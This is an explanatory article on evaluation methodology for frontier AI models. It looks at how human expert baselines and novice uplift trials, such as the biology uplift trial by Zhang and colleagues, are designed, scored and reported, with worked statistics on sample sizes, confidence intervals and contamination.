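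"Would need" sounds like an estimate, but in a footnote Anthropic calls this a like-for-like comparison with a skilled human on the same task, which sounds more like a measurement. Anthropic doesn't say who the researcher was, whether there was more than one, whether they had AI tools, or how long Claude worked. It warns in the same footnote that the size of a speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52x speedup against 4x doesn't mean Claude is 13 times better than a researcher. A person who reached 4x in a day seems unlikely to get near 52x by the end of the week, but Anthropic reports no result for a longer attempt.

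Anthropic's article also describes a better-documented comparison. Two researchers spent about a week on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed about 23% of the gap between a minimum and a maximum score. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, they had 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. Two people are a very small sample, but readers can see how unequal the budgets were.

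Anthropic also credits Claude with more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a human four years, and Anthropic presents the figure as that engineer's guess. A developer that wants to cite its 20 or 8 hours as evidence could likewise state in a sentence whether someone timed a person or made an estimate, and who did so.

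### Whether baseliners should have AI tools

METR banned AI tools on its HCAST tasks and excluded attempts in which people had used them. It allowed AI tools on its RE-Bench tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. The time horizon therefore combines tasks that people did without AI tools with a few on which they could use the AI tools of the time.

Banning AI keeps a baseline useful for longer. Human ability changes slowly, so an unaided baseline from 2024 is still meaningful in 2026, whereas one that includes an AI assistant goes out of date whenever a better assistant appears. A ban also suits thresholds that refer to conditions at an earlier time, as OpenAI's do.

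In software, however, few people may work without AI for much longer. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase in May 2026. In a poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller. If an engineer works even twice as fast with AI, a task that METR rates at eight hours takes them four.

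One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months. They might do worse on an unaided coding test now than they would have a few years ago. A developer could then report that its model beats experts when part of the gap exists because the experts had handed their coding to earlier models.

Whether baseliners can use AI affects what the developer can claim. If a model outscores unaided specialists, the developer can say it exceeds human ability under the test conditions. Outscoring specialists who have a good AI assistant is harder and more relevant to whether the model could replace working staff, which is what Anthropic's and Google's AI research thresholds are about. If the assistant is last year's model, a win may show only that the new model is better than the old one. Giving experts the same model that is being tested shows whether they add anything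 to it. However, experts who simply paste in the model's answers will score about the same as the model, and a tie would then be very little evidence of their own skill.

For dangerous biology, the unaided baseline should probably stay the main one, because the main worry is that a model will supply expertise that is otherwise scarce. For software and AI research, a developer that can run only one baseline learns more from experts who have the tools they use at work, as long as it names those tools and their versions. Testing some experts with AI and some without would be better still, and would begin to resemble an uplift trial.

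A ban on AI assistants also has to be enforced. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' example disclosure worked remotely with open internet access, and the disclosure doesn't describe how the developer kept them from using AI assistants. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so a participant can accidentally break the rule with an ordinary search. METR's screen recordings are intrusive, but they let it find and remove attempts that broke the rule.

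## Comparing a model's score with a human score

Even with suitable experts and reasonable testing conditions, a human score is comparable with a model's only if the people and the model answered the same questions in the same format, and the developer marked and summarised their answers in the same way. Otherwise, part of the gap may come from differences in testing or scoring.

Suppose experts would score 80% on the easy half of a test and 40% on the hard half, but the developer saves money by giving them only the hard half. The model takes the whole test and scores 55%, so it appears to be 15 points ahead of the experts, although they would have averaged 60% on the full test. The developer could fix this without more testing by scoring the model only on the questions the experts answered.

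*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a study of claims about GPT-4's abilities, warns that a model won't necessarily do equally well on two versions of a task just because people do. This warning applies when a developer changes the answer format but reuses an old human score on the grounds that the change makes no difference to people.

The scoring rule affects the size of the gap even when the same rule is applied to the model and the humans. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses all-or-nothing marking, o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. On the earlier assumption of five independent statements per question, the same answers would mean that o3 got about 85% of the statements right and the virologists 74%, a gap of 11 points.

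### What criterion 5(i-b) requires

STREAM's criterion 5(i-b) requires a model report with a human baseline to give, at minimum, appropriate summary statistics for the people's performance. For full credit, the report must add a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and briefly justify its choice of statistic. It must also disclose any important differences between the human and model tests, such as grading people only on questions in their own field or giving them a random subset. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues add perhaps the most useful instruction, which is that developers should use the same metrics, methods of analysis and level of detail for people and models wherever possible.

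In the specimen disclosure, the 15 fictional experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. All 15 took the full test, and the developer changed only the interface, using a survey form with text boxes. The specimen doesn't explain why the developer chose the mean, so it would narrowly miss full credit under its own standard.

### Chance in the people and in the questions

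The specimen needs an interval because another 15 experts, or another set of questions on the same subject, would have produced a different average. Researchers more easily forget the variation that comes from the questions. *Can We Count on LLMs?* retells an old thought experiment in which two experimenters ask whether people do better with nouns or with verbs. Each picks a list of words at random and recruits participants. One finds that people do better with nouns and the other finds the reverse, both with statistically significant results. The experimenters have learned about the particular words they picked, but very little about nouns and verbs in general. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, conventional methods for planning a study's size have the same weakness because they treat only the participants as a source of random variation.

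Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, separates the two. The simplest case is a crossed design, in which, as NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) explain, every sampled person takes every sampled item. The variance of the average score is then:

Var(mean) = σ²ₚ / nₚ + σ²ᵢ / nᵢ + σ²ₚᵢ / (nₚ × nᵢ)

Here nₚ is the number of people and nᵢ the number of questions. The person variance σ²ₚ measures how much people differ in ability, and the item variance σ²ᵢ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The remaining variance σ²ₚᵢ comes from everything else, such as lucky guesses, lapses of attention, and questions that suit one expert but not another. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the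 average.

The formula divides the person variance only by the number of people. Adding questions gives a more accurate score for each expert who took the test, but no information about the experts who didn't. If the developer happened to recruit a weak group, a longer test will only measure that group's ability more precisely.

The table below uses invented values. Expert ability and question difficulty each have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the average score is 62%.

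| Experts | Questions | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 15 | 500 | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 50 | 3.9 points |
| 60 | 500 | 2.7 points |

Starting from 15 experts and 50 questions, using ten times as many questions reduces the standard error by less than a point, while using four times as many experts reduces it by more than two. With only 15 experts, the standard error can't fall below 5.2 points, however many questions are added.

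Real tests behave similarly. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) applies the theory to school averages and gives variances from a 60-question ACT mathematics test. For comparing schools that take the same test, these variances imply a standard error of about 4.9 points in the average of a school with 15 students. Lengthening the test to 600 questions would reduce that only to 4.7.

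*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found the same problem with human judges. Three annotators rated the emojis that language models produced for 290 items. The reliability of the models' average ratings was 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 with the same items would take 27 annotators. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three annotators, first when one of them was left out, and last when another was.

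A published interval often covers only part of the uncertainty. If a developer calculates it from the spread of the experts' scores, it doesn't reflect how much the scores might change with different questions, because all the experts answered the same ones. That variation matters when the claim is about laboratory troubleshooting in general rather than this particular test, because the questions are then a sample too. Some of the resulting error cancels out when people and the model take the same test, since a hard set of questions lowers both scores, but error from questions that are hard for only one of them remains.

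The interval around a model's score may reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same test. In another STREAM example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. That variation alone would produce almost exactly the example's interval of 42.1% to 52.5%.

Ten runs of one model also cannot replace ten experts. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, found that repeated runs tend to concentrate on a single likely answer. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, and Claude Opus's varied only 10% as much. A narrow interval from repeated runs mostly shows that the model is consistent.

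### Fifteen experts against a model at 70%

Suppose a model scores 70% on the test in the STREAM specimen, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The experts' interval extends 10.3 points either side of 62%. Dividing that by 1.96, the exact multiplier for a 95% interval, gives a standard error of about 5.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

√(5.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.5 points

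Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 10.7, so the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −3 to +19. The best single estimate is that the model leads by 8 points, but it could be far ahead of experts like these or slightly behind them. The data therefore don't establish either that the model exceeds experts or that the two are equal.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the expert scores. Even if the developer ran the model enough times to reduce its standard error to zero, the interval would still run from about −2 to +18. Testing about 30 experts would raise the lower end above zero if both averages and the spread of expert scores stayed the same. A developer planning a new study should recruit more than that, since the next sample might show a smaller gap.

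Checking whether the two intervals overlap, as some readers do, is too strict a test. A model at 74% with the same standard error has an interval from 71.1% to 76.9%, which overlaps with the experts' interval. But the 12-point difference has an interval from about 1 to 23 points, which is evidence that the model scores higher.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimates with confidence intervals over yes-or-no significance tests for uplift trials. The same advice suits human baselines. Writing "8 points above the expert average, 95% interval −3 to +19" takes little more space than "outperforms experts" and shows readers both the estimated lead and how uncertain it is.

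### Average expert, best expert or panel

The calculation so far uses the experts' average score, which can mislead even when researchers have measured it well. If twelve experts score 70% and three who gave up early score 30%, the mean is 62%. A model at 66% then "exceeds the expert average" but does worse than 12 of the 15 experts. A developer using the median (the middle score), which is 70%, would have to report that the model scored lower.

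A percentile shows directly what share of experts the model beats. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a model at 70% beats about two thirds of them. The phrase "outperforms experts" might suggest a much larger share. Percentiles from small samples are very rough, though. If a model beats 10 of 15 experts, it beats 67% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts it would beat runs from about 38% to 88%.

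How hard it is to beat "the best expert" depends on how many people took the test. On the same bell curve, the best of five experts would score about 85% on average, and the best of 15 about 97%. A developer could therefore make it easier for a model to beat the best expert by recruiting fewer people.

The human results for ARC-AGI-2 show how much the choice of statistic can matter. In this set of visual puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, listed two human scores in its launch announcement, 60% for the average and 100% for "at least 2 humans". A model that scored 80% would beat the human average but fall 20 points short of the second score.

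The 100% doesn't describe any individual. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) records 407 participants making 13,405 attempts at test grids, or about 33 each, while a single evaluation set contains 120 tasks. The figure also partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks. According to ARC Prize's summary of the paper, also titled *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), nine or ten people tried each task on average, and the designers excluded any task that fewer than two of them solved. A task that only one person in five can solve would still have a 62% chance of being kept if ten people tried it. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and for those a participant needed to solve only one grid to count as solving the task.

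Pooled scores also rise with the size of the pool. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the earlier ARC-AGI-1, gave each task to about ten people with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The paper notes that more people or more attempts would probably have raised the figure. Pooling has the same effect on machine scores. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%.

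Even the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 has four reported values. The launch announcement gives 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including grids from tasks that didn't make the final set. They also give 66%, apparently for the tasks in the final set, and 75% when they aggregate the results by task. A model that scored 65% would be above the first two averages but below the others.

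The announcement also lists 98% for ARC-AGI-1 in the "at least 2 humans" row, but this seems to be the higher of two individual scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. The 98% makes ARC-AGI-1 look slightly harder for people than ARC-AGI-2, but the averages in the announcement, 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1 and 60% for ARC-AGI-2, suggest that it is easier.

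A preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and 88% with far more compute. Chollet and colleagues describe this as passing the "nominal human baseline", which must be an average of some kind, because both of the original testers scored higher than o3. The 64.2% human average isn't directly comparable with o3's scores either, because it comes from a public set of tasks and o3's scores come from a semi-private one. The paper says that difficulty may vary between sets.

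ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, after releasing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 scores 1%. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched to the median player's in April 2026 because a lucky early choice could determine the second-best player's count.

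Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions on a level, the median player 20 and a model 40. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median raises the model's score from about 6% to 25%, although the model has played no better. ARC Prize reports that this and another scoring change raised overall scores by only half a percentage point, but the effect would be larger for a model that plays nearly as efficiently as people. The new baseline may still represent better-than-typical players, because people who never finish a level have no action count for it. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players finished.

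### Several attempts for the model, one for the person

Counting the best of a model's attempts is another form of pooling. In an example table from STREAM, the same fictional model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It scores 63.7% when it has extra supporting software and computing and the developer keeps the best of five answers. The experts score 62%, so the developer could report that the model is below or above expert level depending on which row it chooses.

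The user also has to be able to recognise the best answer. A programmer can run five versions of some code and use the one that passes its tests, so a best-of-five score is a fairly good measure of what that programmer gets from the model. A beginner who gets five conflicting suggestions for a failed experiment, and can't judge between them, may be little better off than with one. McCaslin and colleagues still expect maximum scores to be informative in most cases, partly because even one dangerous answer could have serious consequences. That is a good reason to publish the model's maximum score, but that score still isn't comparable with an average over people who had one attempt.

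People would also score higher with extra attempts. If an expert had a 62% chance on every question and each attempt were independent, five attempts would raise the score to 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because people repeat their mistakes, as models do. On the same assumption, the specimen model's score would have risen from 47.3% to 96%, but it reached only 63.7%, even with the additional software and computing.

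The fairest solution is to give people and models the same number of attempts, as ARC Prize does on ARC-AGI-2, where both get two. If testing the experts again is too expensive, the developer can compare their average score with the model's average score over single attempts, and report the model's best-of-five score separately.

### When a large gap survives a weak baseline

A developer may reply that none of this matters if the model scores far enough above humans. STREAM accepts a version of this argument by letting a developer omit the human baseline when less capable models have already scored substantially above experts.

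The reply works well against sampling error. With the specimen's 15 experts and a model standard error of 1.5 points, a lead of about 11 points is enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero. The guidelines for uplift trials set a stricter standard for new causal claims, equivalent to a 99.5% interval, which would require a lead of about 15 points. A model at 90% leads by 28 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 39, and easily meets both standards.

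With five experts and the same spread, the interval for that lead would run from about 3 to 53, barely excluding zero. It would be that wide partly because five scores give a poor estimate of the spread, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. With three experts, the interval would include zero.

A large gap is less protection against bias, which recruiting more experts doesn't remove. In STREAM's examples, which use invented figures, microbiologists score 12.9 points higher on questions in their main specialism than on another topic, and the model gains 16.4 points from best-of-five scoring and its other advantages. A developer that tested experts outside their specialism and reported the model's score with those advantages could inflate the gap by about 29 points, enough to account for the whole of a 28-point lead. Developers could easily combine the two practices by accident.

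On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 led the virologists by 21.7 points. If only 16 virologists took the test, the smallest number consistent with SecureBio's results, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the lead. But the virologists might have closed the gap with more than 30 minutes per question or a colleague to consult. Assuming five statements per question, as before, they would have matched o3 by getting 85% of the statements right instead of 74%. If o3 had scored 90%, they would have needed to get 98% of the statements right, and a longer time limit would probably not have been enough.

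## What an uplift trial report must describe

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, so its report has to describe both groups and anything besides the model that might have made their results differ.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues is a good worked example. It had 57 participants and used eight sets of biology questions and tasks, all done on a computer. Beginners without AI averaged 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The researchers published what they paid participants, which models were available and several of their own mistakes, so readers can follow the trial from recruitment to grading.

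### What practitioners say goes wrong

Most advice on reporting these trials comes from people who have run them. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. RAND, a US research institute, published the results in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which may not have been formally peer reviewed. Six of the 16 trials the interviewees discussed were about biology. The median trial had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

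The interviewees described difficulties at every stage, from choosing a control group to interpreting a result after the model has changed. Only one of them worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more, so the study is a better guide to trials at universities and research institutes than to developers' own trials.

McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed practitioners and put provisional advice on uplift trials in an appendix to STREAM, whose scored criteria cover only benchmarks. The field is small, and two SecureBio researchers, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, co-wrote both STREAM and the trial by Zhang and colleagues. When these sources agree, their agreement may partly reflect the same people's experience.

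### The people and the task

"Novice" could mean a school leaver or a physics professor. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to report how they defined the word when recruiting, as well as participants' education and their experience with the subject and AI.

Zhang and colleagues defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' self-reported backgrounds. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks, usually one each.

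The participants were beginners in biology, but some had already tested language models or written prompts for them. Those participants would probably get more out of a model than most beginners, which would raise the measured uplift. Including them is reasonable if the concern is a technically able attacker, but it makes the trial a poor guide to uplift for the general public. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so every misuse trial relies on stand-ins, and the report should explain how closely they resemble the attackers of concern.

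The task is usually a stand-in too. Researchers may replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, or test only one of several routes to the same goal. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that tasks done entirely on paper or on a computer were highly dubious proxies for real threats. That criticism applies to every task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

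### Assigning people to groups

If participants could choose their group, the keenest AI users would probably choose the model, and nobody could tell whether they did better because of the model or because of their own skill. Random assignment prevents this on average, but in a small trial most of the skilled people can still end up in one group by chance. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' AI experience and subject knowledge first, then randomising separately within each set of similar participants. The report should also say who made the assignments and whether anyone could predict them.

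Zhang and colleagues assigned the 47 programmers at random. They planned for 15 people per coding task, or seven or eight in each group, so one or two strong programmers could noticeably change the results.

The other ten participants alternated between working with AI and without it. Each person was compared with themselves, so differences in ability between people mattered much less. But someone who learned some virology from a model on one question could use it on the next, when they had no AI, and this would shrink the measured uplift. Participants could also work out when they would next have AI, because they chose their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that showed their starting condition. A rule to work on the question set with the fewest completed tasks limited how much they could exploit this. These problems probably had little effect on the results, but readers would not have known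 about them if the report had described the trial only as "randomised".

### Models, safeguards and AI training

A developer can update a model without changing its name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the model their team planned to use had started refusing far more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A trial report should therefore give the exact model version and the dates of use. It should also list any extra tools, such as web search.

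Zhang and colleagues gave the treatment group several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an hour, participants could also use Gemini Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

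Giving participants several models is realistic, because an attacker could check one model's answers against another's. But the trial then can't show how much any single model helped, so a developer couldn't rely on it as evidence about its own model.

The report must also state whether the models' safeguards were on. A trial with safeguards on measures what a beginner can get from the public product, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what the model could provide if someone bypassed them. Low uplift with safeguards on may show only that the model refused to help.

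In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The figure is the share whose written comments showed no sign of difficulty in an automated analysis, but people don't mention everything that slows them down. It also matches 69 out of 77, although the trial had only 57 participants, so it probably counts something other than individuals. The same analysis found "LLM refusal" in the comments of 22% of the control group, which was given no LLM, so either the labelling was unreliable or some control participants broke the rules by using one.

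Participants' skill with AI matters as much as which model they have. The one interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A new user may not think of even basic techniques, such as uploading a photograph of a failed experiment.

Training can fix some of this. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the treatment group is trained, the training may also teach those participants some biology, and the resulting gain would be wrongly attributed to the model. Training everyone before assigning them to groups is safer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with a four-hour session in their 153-person laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

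### Time, pay and effort

Developers' model reports often leave out even basic details. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

Zhang and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions, 5 hours for a coding task and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants could stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since their last checkpoint. The non-coding participants earned $28 an hour and the coding participants $50.

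If participants decide when to stop, those in the control group may get discouraged and quit sooner, and part of the measured uplift would then come from the treatment group trying for longer. Zhang and colleagues' data help to check this, because participants submitted their best answer so far every 30 minutes. On all three tests that asked people to pick every correct statement, the treatment group's answers were closer to the answer key at every checkpoint, including the early ones, so early quitting can't account for the whole difference. The researchers measured closeness by counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to match the key, so the treatment group's advantage doesn't depend on all-or-nothing marking either.

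McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers in most threat scenarios are highly motivated. But a bonus also gives control participants a reason to cheat. Most of the people who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues were in-person staff with no performance bonus, so they had little reason to use a forbidden chatbot or to spend a sixth hour on a hard question.

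### What "internet only" means

Many trial reports describe the control group as having "internet only" access. A few years ago, that meant search results and the pages they linked to, but now it can include AI-written answers that appear above the results.

Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview summary at the top of the page. This removes the most obvious source of AI help, though some links may still lead to model-written text.

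Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources". McCaslin and colleagues say such wording is meant to exclude AI's influence on the control group. A fixed date would also give results from different years a common reference point.

In practice, researchers can't give participants "the internet of 2023". Search engines have changed since then, AI-written pages have multiplied, and participants remember what chatbots have taught them. People also already had AI in 2023, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. The phrase describes the researchers' aim, but readers also need to know which sites, search engines and tools participants could use, which ones the researchers blocked, and how they blocked them.

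The right control group depends on the question a trial is meant to answer. Paskov and colleagues found that control groups varied widely, with some trials allowing only basic search and others providing access to human experts or alternative software. Suppose 10% of beginners would succeed with web pages alone, 25% with today's AI-assisted search and 40% with a new model. The new model provides 30 percentage points of uplift over web pages alone and 15 over the AI-assisted search anyone can already use. The 30-point figure is more relevant to how much AI has changed the risk overall, and the 15-point figure to whether releasing this model would add to it. Unless a report describes the control group, readers can't tell which comparison its uplift figure is based on.

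The two groups should also use similar software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. If the treatment group gets a well-designed workspace and the control group gets a bare browser, some of the uplift may come from the workspace.

### How contamination shrinks measured uplift

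A control participant can use AI on a phone, at home in the evening, or indirectly by talking to someone in the treatment group. This contamination makes the two groups more alike, so it usually makes the model look less helpful than it is.

Suppose 40% of people can do a task without AI and 60% can do it with AI, so the true uplift is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as anyone else, 45% of that group will succeed and the measured uplift will fall to 15 points. Treatment participants who ignore the model also reduce it. If a fifth of them never use it, only 56% of the treatment group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 11 points. In general:

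measured uplift = (a − c) × true uplift

Here a is the share of the treatment group that uses AI, and c is the share of the control group that does. In the example, a − c = 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, and 0.55 × 20 = 11 points.

Researchers who know both shares can reverse the calculation by dividing the measured uplift by a − c. This works only if AI helps participants who break the rules as much as it helps everyone else, and if group assignment affects results only through AI use. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main result compare all participants by assigned group, whether or not they followed the rules. A corrected estimate can serve as a check.

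Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, but this can overcorrect. Suppose a quarter of the control group cheated, and they were its most determined members. Without cheating, 55% of them would have succeeded, compared with 35% of the rest. Removing them lowers the control group's success rate to 35%. The treatment group still includes its own most determined people and stays at 60%, so the trial appears to show 25 points of uplift instead of the true 20. A good report gives the result both with and without the rule-breakers.

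Prevention is better than either correction. The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, scheduling the two groups at different times, and an amnesty at the end in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay or facing other penalties. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices and the network, yet 4 of their 76 control participants still reported using it occasionally. Some participants may not confess even with an amnesty, so the true number in any trial may be higher than reported.

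Zhang and colleagues logged model use on their own platform but acknowledge that this couldn't detect use elsewhere. They argue that participants paid by the hour had little incentive to cheat. This argument is fairly convincing for the staff who answered written questions, but they don't make the same case for the programmers.

If control participants secretly use AI, the trial will usually understate the model's true effect. This contamination is a bigger problem when a trial finds little or no uplift than when it finds a large one. When a developer reports that its model barely helped, readers need good evidence that the control group worked without AI.

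### Blinding and grading

Patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot, so participants in an uplift trial know which group they are in. Those with AI may try harder because they expect to do well, and those without it may give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat this either as a distortion or as part of how people use AI. The choice depends on whether the trial is meant to measure the model's ability or its practical effect, and the report should state which.

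Researchers should report whether graders knew which participants had AI, which matters most for long written answers that require judgement. Even if researchers remove names and shuffle the order, writing style may still reveal the group. Zhang and colleagues found that AI-assisted responses were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. An experienced grader might recognise this and, consciously or not, mark those answers differently. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess each answer's group, then reporting how often they were right.

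Reports should also state how many people graded each answer and how closely the graders agreed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a minimum score of 0.70 on a standard measure of agreement.

Most of the tests Zhang and colleagues used had fixed answers, so graders had little room for bias. The staff who collected the data had no access to the answers, except on two public tests, and saw no results until collection was finished.

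The exception was a long virology task marked against a list of criteria. The researchers accidentally left out an instruction that three of the ten criteria in the last part depended on. They marked the participants on the other seven and the standalone models on all ten. The omission doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups of participants, because both had the same incomplete instructions, but their scores are hard to compare with the models'.

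### What the novice trial found

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The researchers report an accuracy of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval implies that accuracy with AI was between 12% and 27%.

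The average hides large differences between tasks. These are four of the results:

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| "Fragment" coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

The long virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help. The researchers think this is because they gave all participants a scientific paper containing most of what the task required, and time to read it. If so, the result shows little about how much AI helps someone who has to find the paper first. On another coding task, nobody in either group scored at all, so the task couldn't have detected uplift of any size.

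Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The novices were allowed at least three times as long per question as the experts, so this result is poor evidence that AI gives a beginner an expert's ability. The comparison between the two groups of novices is much more reliable because both groups had the same time limits.

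The novices with AI usually did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. The researchers interpret this as people and models working well together on open-ended problems, but the novices may have done better because some questions were available online. A few participants found questions from this exam posted in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. The novices' score also matches five correct answers out of 18, so finding one or two questions online could have put them ahead.

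*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a trial's result without claiming more than the evidence supports. A report on this trial that followed the template could state that, among 57 people with little laboratory experience working in sessions of up to 13 hours, access to several models available in the first half of 2025 multiplied the odds of success on computer-based biology tasks by about 4.2 (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) compared with internet search without AI. Claims about laboratory work, other users or later models would need more evidence.

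### Later users and later models

The gap between the novices and the standalone models suggests that such a result could quickly become outdated. On the molecular biology test, participants would have nearly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers. People who have learned when to trust a model could therefore show much more uplift than these participants did, even with the same model.

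A newer model may change the result again because it may know more, explain itself better, spot a beginner's mistake without being asked, or refuse more often. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that repeating an uplift trial means recruiting a new group of people, which isn't always realistic. A developer may then be tempted to rely on an old trial. This is especially risky if the old trial found no uplift, because a stronger model may help where a weaker one didn't.

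The tools available to the control group also improve over time. Suppose 30% of beginners succeed with a model this year and 10% without it, and two years later 50% succeed with a newer model and 40% without it, because ordinary search and office software now contain good AI. Measured uplift has halved, from 20 points to 10, although beginners in both groups have become far more capable. One interviewee compared this to a boiling frog, because the comparison point shifts in small steps and the overall change is easy to miss. A report should therefore give both groups' success rates as well as the difference between them.

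Paskov and colleagues collected several proposals for keeping the evidence current. Shared sets of tasks would let later trials repeat earlier ones. If developers kept old versions of their models available, researchers could test new participants on an old model and see how much of any increase came from people's growing skill. Companies that release a product in stages could compare customers who already have it with those still waiting, at little extra cost. That could work well for programming or office tasks, but no developer could ask its customers to attempt the work behind a biological weapon. Researchers studying such risks would still have to recruit participants for another trial.

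## Sample size and uncertainty in uplift trials

The number of people such a trial needs depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For a trial that compares the average scores of two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the effect size d is the true difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the risk researchers accept of declaring an effect when there is none. For the usual 5%, allowing for a difference in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power researchers want, and is 0.84 for 80%.

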